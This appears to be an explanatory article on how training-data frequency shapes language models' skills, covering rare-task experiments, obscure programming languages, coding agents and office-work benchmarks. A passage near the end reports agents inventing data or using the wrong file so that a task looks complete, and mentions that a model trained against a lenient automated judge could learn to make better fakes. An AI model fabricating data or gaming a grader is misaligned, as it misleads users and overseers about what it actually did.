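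The theory also explains why a model's average penalty falls smoothly as developers add data and parameters, even though particular abilities can appear quite suddenly. Michaud and colleagues reproduced this pattern by training networks on 500 artificial puzzles. In each one, a network had to determine whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones included an odd number of ones. Some puzzles came up much more often than others. The networks learned each puzzle fairly abruptly, roughly from most to least common, while the average penalty over all 500 fell smoothly.

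The evidence from real language models is weaker. For most tokens, Pythia's predictions improved at several model sizes instead of jumping at one. The theory can explain this if most predictions draw on several skills, but Michaud and colleagues concede that a gradual process might be the simpler explanation. They also sorted 10,000 of the smallest Pythia model's predictions into groups that seemed to rely on the same parameters. One group contained predictions that continued a numbered sequence. The sizes of the groups fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, where the theory predicts −1.08. The method has an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory and with many others.

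The rate of improvement also depends on assumptions about learning speed. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a "Domino" model in which the number of skills learned grows in proportion to training steps, so a late skill takes no longer to learn than an early one. With *a* = 1, the error then falls as 1/*S* after *S* steps, compared with 1/√*S* in the model of Michaud and colleagues. The paper does not present the Domino model as a full description of scaling either.

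### Skills that the text never calls for

If no example in the corpus calls for a skill, then *D* × *p* stays at zero however much text of the same kind is added to *D*, and the model never reaches the threshold. Similarly, collecting more recipes does not help a baker learn how hard to knead if none of them include that information.

General text covers very rare skills almost as poorly. With the numbers used in the table, skill 1,000 comes up 0.6 times in a million examples. A developer would have to collect about 164 million examples of general text to get 100 that call for that skill, but could instead write those 100 directly. This is one reason to commission examples, as OpenAI does for office work.

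The calculation treats every skill as independent, which Michaud and colleagues suspect is wrong. A skill that combines several common ones may need few or no examples of its own. The derivation also covers only what a model learns from prediction, not from reinforcement learning.

A skill's place in the list depends on how much text involves it, which is a poor measure of how useful the skill is. Training applies the same penalty formula to a token in a celebrity profile as to one in a safety manual. The web corpus that Wettig's group sorted had far more text about entertainment than about industry and farming combined. Shift 13 is a common cipher because forum members use it to hide spoilers. A formula that a hospital uses every day to set a drug dose may be no more complicated than converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but if it appears only in internal documents, a web corpus will not contain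 it.

Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast a future ability by estimating how often the skill would help predict the training text. Anyone who tried this for job tasks would again lack document counts. They would also need to know which text-predicting skills a given job depends on.

### Larger models and the rarest tasks

Model size enters the theory as storage. If every skill takes up *C* parameters, a model with *N* parameters has room for about *N*/*C* skills, and it fills that room with the most common ones. The formula researchers usually fit to the prediction penalty *L* has a similar implication:

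*L* = *L*₀ + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L*₀ is the part of the penalty that no model can remove, and *A*, *B*, α and β are constants fitted to measurements. With unlimited data, the last term disappears but *A*/*N*^α remains. According to this formula, a small model can't learn to predict some part of the text, however long it trains.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, investigated what that part consists of. Because natural tasks are hard to count, they invented two and mixed them into ordinary training text at frequencies they controlled. They assigned the numbers 0 to 99 to 100 arbitrary words. The first task was to judge whether one word's number is lower than another's. For example, "address analyze pony" means that the number for "address" is lower than the number for "analyze", because "pony" stands for true. The second task was to add two of the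 hidden numbers and keep the last two digits of the sum. Each task had 10,000 possible examples. The researchers trained on half and tested on the other half, so a model could not pass the test by memorizing.

They trained models with about 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens. The models processed text in batches of 1,024 sequences, adjusting their parameters after each batch. The frequency of the invented tasks ranged from roughly 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. A full run had about 50,000 batches, so it included about 5,000 examples at the lowest frequency.

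Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than smaller ones. They also did better on the examples kept for testing, which means they had learned the hidden order of the words. The addition task was harder, and only the larger models at the higher frequencies learned to add pairs they had not seen. Within a single training run, the model learned the more common tasks earlier. Two arithmetic tasks that occur naturally in the training text, tracked for comparison, fitted the same order.

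Huang and colleagues argue that a small model lacks room for a rare task and also forgets it between appearances, because each batch of other text changes some of the same parameters. They illustrate the forgetting with a single artificial neuron trained on two tasks. Each example of the common task shrinks what the neuron gained from the last example of the rare one. After *G* common examples, about *e*^(−2η*G*) of that gain is left, where η is the size of each training adjustment. If η is 0.01, the neuron keeps about 82% after 10 common examples but only 14% after 100. With two neurons, each can learn a different task.

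They checked this in the language models by changing the spacing of the examples while keeping the total the same. In one run, each batch contained a single example of the comparison task. In others, the model got 10, 20, 50 or 100 examples together and then none for that many batches. Short gaps made almost no difference, but long ones left the model worse at the task. Larger models retained more from one group of examples to the next. Ordinary text barely disturbed the neurons that handled the task in the 1-billion-parameter model, but changed them almost at random in the 20-million-parameter model.

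Factors other than frequency mattered even in this setting. In experiments, simpler networks could learn a complicated task later than a rarer but simpler one. The useful measure was how often a piece of a task came up, multiplied by the reduction in error from learning it.

Huang and colleagues present their account as a complement to other explanations of why larger models do better, and their largest model is small by commercial standards. If the result holds more widely, a very large model can learn from a few thousand scattered examples that would have no lasting effect on a small one, so size partly makes up for a shortage of examples. Adding examples may still be more efficient than adding parameters, as the researchers point out, and their small models had the capacity for the rare tasks in principle. Neither approach helps with a task that has no examples, unless someone produces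 some.

### Where frequency hardly matters

Grammar is a clear counterexample. In *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models*, Yu, Sie and colleagues (2020) tested three early models (GPT-2, BERT and Transformer-XL) on 704 to 916 nouns each. They gave each model pairs of sentences, such as "The cat next to the boys jumps" and the same sentence with "jump", and measured how strongly it favored the correct one. For each noun, they used 500 pairs in each of ten kinds of sentence.

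The models did better on some nouns than on others. In 24 of 30 comparisons between two models, nouns that one model did well on tended to be nouns the other did well on too. Frequency explained at most 0.1% of the variation, and the models did no worse on nouns that occurred about 100 times in the corpus than on nouns that occurred a million times. Yu and colleagues also found that the models could learn the grammar of an invented noun from a few examples. They did not find out what made some real nouns harder than others.

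These results are easier to reconcile with the cipher results if we consider what a model has to learn in each case. English text contains an enormous number of sentences in which a verb agrees with its subject, so agreement is among the most common skills in the training data. For each new noun, the model only has to learn which form is singular and which is plural, and 100 occurrences seem to be enough. The study provides little evidence about nouns that occur only once or twice, or about tasks whose general rule is itself rare.

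The 25 shifts also share a rule, and a person who had learned it would treat them like the nouns. GPT-4 answered as though it had learned only three of the shifts, each as a separate cipher. It is hard to predict how well a model will do on a rare task without testing it, because the skill it has learned may be broader or narrower than the task as people define it. The same is true of a programming language with little public code, which may share most of its structure with languages that have a lot.

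## Programming: work whose product is text

Programmers leave a fuller public record of their work than most professions do. Their product is text, and most programming languages in everyday use have plenty of public code. GitHub, a website where developers store code and work on it together, keeps each project's revision history, so anyone can see which lines a developer changed, when, and often why. Manuals describe how the languages work. On Stack Overflow, a question site, people post code that fails and others explain how to fix it. Together, these sources give a language model descriptions of programming, its results and much of its process as text.

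### One bug, from report to release

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes the usual steps on GitHub. To see what each step leaves behind, suppose a user of a calendar program sets a reminder for the 31st of every month and gets none in February.

| Step | What the public record keeps | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The user reports the bug | The complaint and the replies | What the user wanted to happen in February, unless someone asks |
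| A developer looks for the cause | Often nothing | The files she read and the guesses she ruled out |
| The team decides what the program should do in short months | Perhaps one line: "use the last day" | The video call where they considered skipping the month or using March 1 |
| The developer changes the code | The exact lines before and after, with a short explanation | Attempts she deleted before saving |
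| She adds a test that expects a reminder on February 28 | The test and whether the code passes it | Cases that nobody thought of |
| A colleague reviews the change | His comments and her corrections | Whatever he checked without commenting |
| The team merges the change and releases a new version | The date, the version number and a list of changes | Whether the fix satisfied the user |

A commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request is a request for colleagues to review and merge those changes. A finished commit may show a small, obvious correction without showing the two hours a programmer spent finding where to make it. Companies can now record some of this search process themselves, because the software that runs a coding agent (a model that can edit files and run programs) can log every command the agent tries.

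The record also supplies practice material. A company can restore the code to its state before the fix, give a model the bug report and run the tests on the model's code. This produces a score for reinforcement learning at very little cost. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of coding agents, uses real GitHub issues from popular Python projects in much the same way.

### The same problems in rarer languages

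Rare programming languages help separate the effect of public text from the effect of automatic scores, because a computer can test a program in any language, but the amount of public code varies enormously between languages. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, translated 227 hard problems into nine languages and tested four models on them. Two of the languages, Gleam and MoonBit, are so new that the models' training data probably contained almost nothing about them. Each model received a description of a function and its opening line, and had to write the rest. The table shows the share of problems that three of the four models solved in one attempt, averaged over ten runs.

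| Language | Public GitHub projects, July 2025 | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Qwen 2.5 Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 78% | 89% | 71% |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 59% | 86% | 73% |
| R | 981,000 | 55% | 80% | 48% |
| Lua | 517,000 | 65% | 69% | 62% |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 54% | 84% | 32% |
| Julia | 81,000 | 52% | 73% | 48% |
| Racket | 22,200 | 32% | 52% | 33% |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
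| MoonBit | 400 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

These models are old now, but the pattern is still informative. Haskell has less than a hundredth as many projects as Java, yet o3-mini did almost as well in it as in Java. Scores drop sharply between Racket and Gleam. Most of the failures in the two new languages were syntax errors, meaning that the code broke the language's basic rules and could not run. On much easier problems the models scored up to 20%, partly because the answer sometimes looks the same in a familiar language. For example, the line that computes the volume of a cube in MoonBit would also work in Java.

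Popularity alone does not determine the order of the languages in the middle of the table. Three of the four models did better in Lua than in R, which Giagnorio and colleagues attribute to Lua's resemblance to Python. *A Multi-Language Object-Oriented Programming Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that models sometimes score higher in less-used languages than in widely used ones. But its less-used languages include C# and PHP, which still have a lot of public code, so the result is weak evidence about languages that have little.

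Giagnorio and colleagues then tried to make up for the missing text. When they put five relevant examples in the prompt, GPT-4o's score on the hard problems rose from 0.9% to 8.1% in MoonBit but only from 1.0% to 1.2% in Gleam. Extracts from the documentation did about as well. Further training helped much more. They continued the pretraining of Qwen 2.5 Coder on nearly all the usable public code and documentation they could find, which came to 28.3 million tokens for Gleam and 13.7 million for MoonBit. They did this with the base model, the version before post-training, because further pretraining can damage a model's ability to follow instructions. Afterwards they restored that ability by arithmetic on the parameters:

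*new model* = *base model trained on the language* + (*instruction model* − *base model*)

The combined model solved 26% of the hard problems in Gleam and 33% in MoonBit. With fewer than 14 million tokens of MoonBit, it matched the original instruction model's 33% in Racket, a language with 55 times as many projects. So little text was presumably enough because the model could already program and mainly lacked the new syntax. Developers can also generate training text for a rare language. *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes MultiPL-T, a method that translates code from languages such as Python and trains a model on the translations.

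### Languages designed to be difficult

Some programming languages are rare because their inventors made them awkward on purpose. Brainfuck has only eight commands, Whitespace ignores everything except spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs read like plays. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on the same 80 problems in five such languages and in Python and JavaScript. The best models solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript. The highest score in any of the obscure languages was 11.2%, and no model solved a problem in those languages above the easiest of four difficulty levels.

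The prompts already included documentation for the language, and three worked examples added only 0.8 percentage points on average. Examples can help more when the obscure language resembles a common one. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (Sharma and Chopra) covers four other languages, including Pyth, a relative of Python, and reports that examples raised accuracy in Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8%.

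Sharma and Chopra argue that lack of data is the main cause of the low scores, since models do well on much harder problems in familiar notation. But an awkward language would be hard to write even with plenty of examples, and scores do not always rise with the number of GitHub projects. Befunge-98, which arranges its commands on a grid, has fewer tagged projects than Whitespace (86 against 125), yet models solved some problems in Befunge-98 and none in Whitespace. Sharma and Chopra concede that proving their claim would require an artificial language, so that researchers could vary how much of it a model sees in training while keeping its difficulty fixed.

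A follow-up a few months later changes how to read those scores. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) used four of the five languages but let the models work as agents. An agent could run its code without limit, keep its files from one problem to the next and submit up to three answers to hidden tests. GPT-5.4 had solved no Whitespace problems in the first study but now solved all 80. Its best score in Brainfuck rose from 6.2% to 98.8%. Across the four languages, GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%.

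In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the two strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate the code. On one problem, Opus 4.6 wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck by hand and failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed. Python let the agent name memory cells and reuse code, which Brainfuck makes very difficult. When the researchers banned such programs, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems and Opus 4.6 solved 27, down from 79 and 64. JavaScript and Rust worked about as well as Python for GPT-5.4 and only somewhat less well for Opus 4.6. The ban made little difference on Whitespace and Shakespeare, so being able to run and correct code must account for much of the improvement there.

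Practice did not help every agent this much. Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3%, although all six agents in the study score between 73% and 80% on SWE-bench Verified. Describing the strategy to weaker agents hardly helped them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without the description, but 64 with a small library of working Python code for building Brainfuck programs. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed near the bottom even with the library.

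The studies suggest that a shortage of text in one programming language matters most when a model has to write the answer in a single attempt. A strong agent can make up for much of the shortage by running code and drawing on languages it writes well. This ability still depends on a very large record of ordinary programming. No one outside the AI companies can check whether post-training included obscure languages.

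### Coding ability in 2026

Older coding tests no longer distinguish well between the best models. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) reports that models get near-perfect scores on established tests, matching or exceeding most human developers. SWE-bench Verified is also much less useful now, because an audit OpenAI published in February 2026 found that leading models had seen some of its problems in training.

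Companies report that AI now writes much of their code. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) collects several of these figures. Google said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, which engineers then reviewed. In September 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put Claude's share at "70, 80, 90 percent". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the share at more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. These are the companies' own figures, and both companies sell coding tools. An outside estimate by Daniotti and colleagues, based on 170,000 GitHub developers, was much lower than Anthropic's figures, at about 29–30% of Python functions by American contributors at the end of 2024.

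Claude's share of the code can also be larger than its share of the work. If a developer spends a morning deciding what a feature should do and Claude then writes it in five minutes, Claude has written all of the code.

### Code and decisions that never become public

Companies keep a lot of code private. Sharma and colleagues point out that many also use internal languages and configuration formats that are absent from public code. An agent with access to the company's files can still read them and run the programs. The experiments with obscure languages suggest that the strongest agents can learn quite a lot this way.

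Requirements that nobody wrote down are a harder problem, because giving an agent more files does not help. In the calendar example, an agent with the bug report and all the code could reasonably skip February, use February 28 or move the reminder to March 1. The team chose the last day of the month in a call, perhaps because many customers use the program to remember their rent. If the agent picks March 1, its code may run without errors but still not do what the team decided. The agent could ask the team, but only if it notices there is a choice to make.

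The same gap affects automatic scores. The test accepts only February 28, so it would reject a different solution that fits the bug report just as well. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. Unwritten requirements may not explain all of these cases, but they are one way a test can be stricter than the task description.

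### Much more code, a few more releases

Demirer and colleagues measured the extent to which faster coding leads to more finished software. They followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers between 2022 and 2026, using public activity and Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows estimated activity, relative to no adoption, after developers adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, or agents that work alone.

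| Measure | Activity relative to no adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Developers choose when to adopt a tool, so some of the increase could reflect a busy period that was about to start anyway. To address this, the researchers matched developers on their previous 12 weeks of activity and ran the same analysis on tools without AI as a check. In randomized trials, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) also found a gain from autocomplete, which increased completed tasks by about 26% among 4,867 developers, though with a wide margin of error. The evidence for agents is more mixed. Demirer and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues in which agents lowered experienced developers' productivity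 by 19%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the small rise in releases by bottlenecks. People still review pull requests and prepare releases, and they cannot do this much faster just because there is more code. The estimates imply an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort at the next stage. In a simplified version with equal weights, output *Y* depends on the amount of code *X* and human effort *H*:

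*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *X* and *H* both start at 1, so does *Y*. Raising *X* to 2.8 while *H* stays at 1 increases *Y* to only about 1.24. Even unlimited code would raise *Y* to no more than 1.26.

Missing records could be part of this bottleneck. If an agent has no record that the team chose the last day of the month, a reviewer has to catch the mistake, and the lost time looks like slow review. But autocomplete raised lines of code by 228%, commits by 36% and releases by only 10%, and missing records probably don't explain most of that gap. Autocomplete proposes code to a developer, who may well have been in the meeting and can reject whatever is wrong. Counting releases may also understate progress, because a team that releases once a month can put more into each version.

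Demand also seems to be a limit. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, most sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users. The data cannot show whether the extra apps are worse or people need longer to find them. The study also leaves out software that companies build for their own use, where private code and unwritten requirements are probably most common, so missing records may limit finished work more there than these figures suggest.

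## Office work: finished documents are online, the steps behind them are not

Programmers often publish the history of their work along with the code, but office workers seldom publish even the finished document. Suppose an analyst at a furniture company is preparing the budget report for the third quarter. She exports the spending figures, compares them with the budget and sees that marketing is $40,000 over. The marketing manager explains by email that the organizer of an October trade fair sent its invoice early. The analyst considers moving the cost to the next quarter, but remembers that the finance director dislikes such adjustments and adds a footnote instead. She also draws a chart comparing departments, then deletes it because it makes one team look careless. The finished four-page report shows neither the adjustment she considered nor the chart she deleted.

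The web has plenty of material that could help a model with those four pages. Listed companies publish quarterly results, cities publish budget reports, accounting courses explain how to compare planned and actual spending, and manuals cover every menu of the spreadsheet program. These sources record results and describe methods and tools, but the steps people took to produce a particular document are mostly missing. The company keeps its ledger and email on private systems. When the analyst deleted the chart, nobody saved a copy, and she never wrote down her reason.

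If models learn office work mainly from finished documents, they should be good at writing a report from supplied facts and worse at finding the facts themselves. Tests of professional work differ in how much fact-finding they require.

### Writing documents from a full brief

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) introduced GDPval, a test based on the work of 44 occupations. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues describe choosing these occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. They took the occupations with the largest total wages in each sector, provided that at least 60% of the work was digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation.

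A task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the document the professional produced in response. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, describe one in which an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a price quote. The model receives the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards online, and produces an Excel file. The professionals averaged 404 minutes (nearly seven hours) per task on the 220 tasks OpenAI made public.

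To grade the results, another expert in the same occupation read the request and the files, compared two unlabeled documents, and picked the better one or declared a tie. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The grading wasn't perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Two experts gave the same verdict only 71% of the time.

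In the first results, experts rated 47.6% of the documents by Claude Opus 4.1 as good as or better than the professional's, the highest score of the seven models. Mint's *ChatGPT GPT-5.5 vs Claude Opus 4.7 vs Gemini 3.1 Pro* gives 84.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (released in April 2026), 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the newer model leads in professional work. The public web can't have gained much about office work in the seven months between the first results and GPT-5.5, so most of the improvement probably came from other sources, such as better base models, post-training on examples by professionals, and better software for creating files.

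The professionals in GDPval worked without AI, which is becoming a less realistic comparison. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) had experts do GDPval's public tasks both with and without AI. GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched or beat the AI-assisted experts about half as often as it did the unassisted ones. A language model judged the work, and it agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons.

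### Checking, and what the brief leaves out

Experts in the original study most often rejected a model's document because it didn't follow all the instructions, and less often because of factual errors. GPT-5 also made obvious formatting mistakes, such as stray black squares in more than half of its PDF files. Patwardhan and colleagues then told it to turn its pages into images and check the layout. The share of runs in which it inspected its own work rose from 15% to 97%, the black squares disappeared, and experts preferred its documents about 5 percentage points more often. GPT-5 could already detect the mistakes, but it rarely checked for them without being told to. A finished PDF doesn't show how its author checked and corrected the pages, which may be one reason a model doesn't learn to do this from finished PDFs.

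Checking also limits how much time a model saves. Suppose a professional asks the model for a document, reviews it, and does the whole task herself if the document isn't good enough. Her expected time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

where *M* is the model's working time, *R* the time for the review, *w* the chance that the document is good enough, and *H* the time she needs without the model. For GPT-5, *M* was about 4.5 minutes, *R* was 109, *w* was 0.39 and *H* was 404. The total is about 360 minutes. GPT-5 produced documents 90 times as fast as a person, but this way of using it made the professional only 1.12 times as fast. Even if every document were good enough, the review would keep the gain to about 3.6 times. The formula is somewhat pessimistic, since people can often repair a document instead of starting again, but it leaves out the cost of serious mistakes that the reviewer misses.

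GDPval excludes work that requires extensive tacit knowledge, personal information, proprietary software or communication with other people. In the budget example, the request would have to mention the early invoice and the director's dislike of adjustments. The model would then do only the last part of the analyst's job, which is also the part that public documents cover best.

Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find particular data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context. Because the tasks stayed the same, this is fairly direct evidence that a full brief makes office work easier for a model. However, the evidence comes from a single model from 2025, and people would probably do worse with a shorter brief too.

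### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) gives a much lower estimate of what models can do. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients on Upwork. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the average project took 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, while the medians were 11.5 hours and $200. The index leaves out physical work and projects in which the freelancer has to deal directly with the client. Human evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a "reasonable client" would accept the AI's as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

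The best agent had an automation rate of 2.5% when the index came out. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Part of the increase comes from changes in the tests. Agents in the early tests had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. Now they have up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticizes the work until it approves the work or the money runs out. Fable 5, which costs more to run, also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with the usual $50.

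One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture but made it with an image generator, and the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. Another client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a different center stone. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but its prongs were flawed. The Center for AI Safety shows three of Fable 5's projects in detail and concludes that none would pass as finished work.

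### Why one model gets 85% and 6%

GPT-5.5 has taken both tests, so the difference between its scores must come from the tests.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the tasks | Professionals wrote them from experience | Freelancers had done them for clients |
| Typical product | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
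| Information supplied | What the task requires | What the task requires |
| Conversation with a client | None | None |
| GPT-5.5's work at least as good as the person's | 84.9% | 6.3% |

Missing context can't account for much of this gap, because both tests supply the necessary information. The greater length of the freelance projects may not explain much of it either. The Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as projects got longer, and if anything rose slightly. Patwardhan and colleagues did find a decline with length in GDPval. For a larger study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues had experienced workers rate more than 17,000 model responses to text-based tasks from O*NET. Tasks that took people ten times as long had a success rate only about 7.6 percentage points lower. In July 2026, Mertens and colleagues reported the same gradual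 decline with more than 60,000 ratings.

The type of product probably matters more. Brand and Burnham point out that the RLI includes only work that evaluators can judge by looking or listening, so it consists largely of multimedia projects. A web corpus contains a huge number of reports and letters, but text extraction discards 3D models and animations. This fits the idea that models do better where the training data is richer. However, the comparison can't separate this cause from two others: models have trouble seeing fine detail, and the test computers run Linux, which rules out standard programs such as Photoshop.

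Legal work doesn't fit the simplest version of the idea, that models do best where online text is abundant. Court decisions, statutes and contracts are plentiful online, yet in the study by Mertens and colleagues legal tasks had the lowest success rate of any job family, at 47%. Text-based tasks in installation, maintenance and repair had the highest, at 73%. Each group rated answers in its own field, so lawyers may have applied stricter standards than repair workers. Success rates depend heavily on the standard required. The curves that Mertens and colleagues fitted to all their models imply that about 59% of responses to a four-hour task were usable without edits, about 48% were at least as good as average work, and 25% were superior.

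Other tests make the model search for the facts. For APEX-Agents, bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote tasks that take about two hours each and put the relevant documents among files from unrelated projects. Brand and Burnham report a top score of 30% on APEX-Agents in February 2026, when the best score on GDPval was 74%. The developers also deliberately made the tasks harder by using language models to revise them.

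In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a benchmark covering eleven fields, from chip design to law. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes a finance task in which a fund is buying most of a snack company and the agent must find the important facts in about 2,000 files. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest overall score, 12%. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish article on the results, reports that every model scored zero in law and that only Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. Safety filters lowered some models' scores in biology and cybersecurity, but they don't explain the zeros in law.

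These results fit the prediction that models do worse when they have to assemble the context themselves. But nobody gave the models the same finance task with the right files already picked out, so the 2,000 files may be only part of the difficulty. The 14 companies that wrote the tasks sell training data to AI developers, so they benefit if tests show that models still need more of it.

### How people and agents do the same task

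In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded the steps that GDPval and the RLI leave out. They hired 48 people through Upwork, three for each of 16 tasks such as checking attendance records, analyzing stocks and designing a logo. Software logged every mouse and keyboard action and took a screenshot each time. Four AI agents did the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of OpenHands, an open-source system designed mainly for coding.

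Raw recordings are hard to learn from. People averaged 5,831 actions per task, or 981 after the researchers merged consecutive keystrokes and scrolling. The agents averaged 34, but an agent can enter an entire file in one action, so the numbers aren't comparable. To get a common unit, the researchers cut each recording wherever the screen changed sharply. A language model then joined neighboring pieces that had the same purpose and named each resulting step. For example, adjusting a column's width, making the header bold and adding borders became "apply formatting to data sheet". The researchers could then match a person's steps with an agent's.

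People mostly worked through the visible interface of their programs, while the agents wrote code for essentially everything, including design. Even agents trained to click and type did this. One possible explanation is that the web has a great deal of code that creates spreadsheets and very few recordings of people making them by hand. But code is also a sensible choice for agents because they can write it in seconds. The agents that wrote Python to produce Brainfuck succeeded with a similar strategy.

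The agents' work was worse than the people's, and some of the faults were hard to notice. Agents made up data to complete a task, or failed to read the user's file and used a different one from elsewhere. An agent that couldn't open the furniture company's ledger might invent plausible marketing costs, and the report would look complete. A model can learn from finished reports what the tables should look like without learning where the numbers come from. Post-training could encourage the same fault if the graders see only the final document.

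In return, the agents finished at least 88% faster and cost at least 90% less than the people. People who used AI tools for help within their usual way of working were 24.3% faster, while those who handed whole parts of a task to the tools were 17.7% slower, mainly because they had to check and debug the results.

The agents in this study ran on models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models are much better at operating a computer. Mint reports scores of 78.7% for GPT-5.5 and 78.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 on OSWorld-Verified, which tests this ability. But the Center for AI Safety considers skilled use of professional software one of the weakest abilities of current agents. Current agents also still need relatively few steps. Artificial Analysis (2026) counted an average of 24 turns per GDPval task for GPT-6 Astra and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1.

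### Producing the missing record

The web lacks these steps, so developers have to get them elsewhere. Oderinwale's essay *Automation's Appetite for Human Traces* identifies two difficulties with this. The recording has to be detailed enough to keep the context without preserving every keystroke, and someone has to infer the intention behind each action. A screen recording of the analyst would show her deleting the chart but not why. The developer could ask her, but experts who explain their decisions afterwards often leave out part of their reasoning.

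Developers can buy examples of office work, as OpenAI does by commissioning them. The RLI's developers bought existing files from freelancers for their test, at an average of $41 per project according to Brand and Burnham, far less than the roughly $600 the original clients had paid. Such files include the client's brief, the inputs and the finished product, but none of the steps between them.

A simulated workplace lets a model produce the steps itself. The start-up Mechanize, founded in April 2025, builds practice environments for software engineering from public documentation and real examples. Oderinwale gives the example of a program that collects apartment listings and suddenly returns nothing, without an error message. The code is fine, but the website has blocked the program for making too many requests. A model that practices on such problems could learn to send requests more slowly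 and check whether new listings appear. For office work, a simulation could include a ledger, an inbox and a marketing manager, played by another model, who explains the invoice only if the agent asks.

Reinforcement learning in a simulated office also requires a score, and documents are much harder to score than code. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the RLI and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about earlier models. It then passed far too many projects by newer models, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, whereas people passed 6.25% of GPT-5.5's. To notice that the bathroom picture was fake, the judge would have had to open and inspect the 3D file, which takes the same skills the worker lacked. A model trained against this judge could learn to make better fakes. The judge still ranked the models roughly correctly, so it is useful for comparing them.

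Written instructions are easier to collect. People who use agents have started to publish "skills", which are packages of instructions for a certain kind of task, often with scripts and templates. Sun, Li and Cheng (2026), in *SPT*, counted 170,226 skills on the software registry npm in February 2026 and 1,640,440 in June. For training, they took 38,040 packages from another site, ClawHub, which came to about 348 million tokens after cleaning. A package often has several files, so they inserted each supporting file right after the instruction line that first mentions it.

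They then continued pretraining three small models on this text. For comparison, they trained the same models on an equal number of tokens of either general text or recorded agent runs, which show the actions an agent took in particular cases. Every version then received the same post-training in calling software functions. The table gives the average score on four tests of tool use.

| Extra training text | 1.6 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
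|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 21.4 | 28.5 |
| General text | 18.2 | 25.8 | 33.3 |
| Recorded agent runs | 20.6 | 28.5 | 44.1 |
| Written skills | 25.4 | 38.4 | 53.5 |

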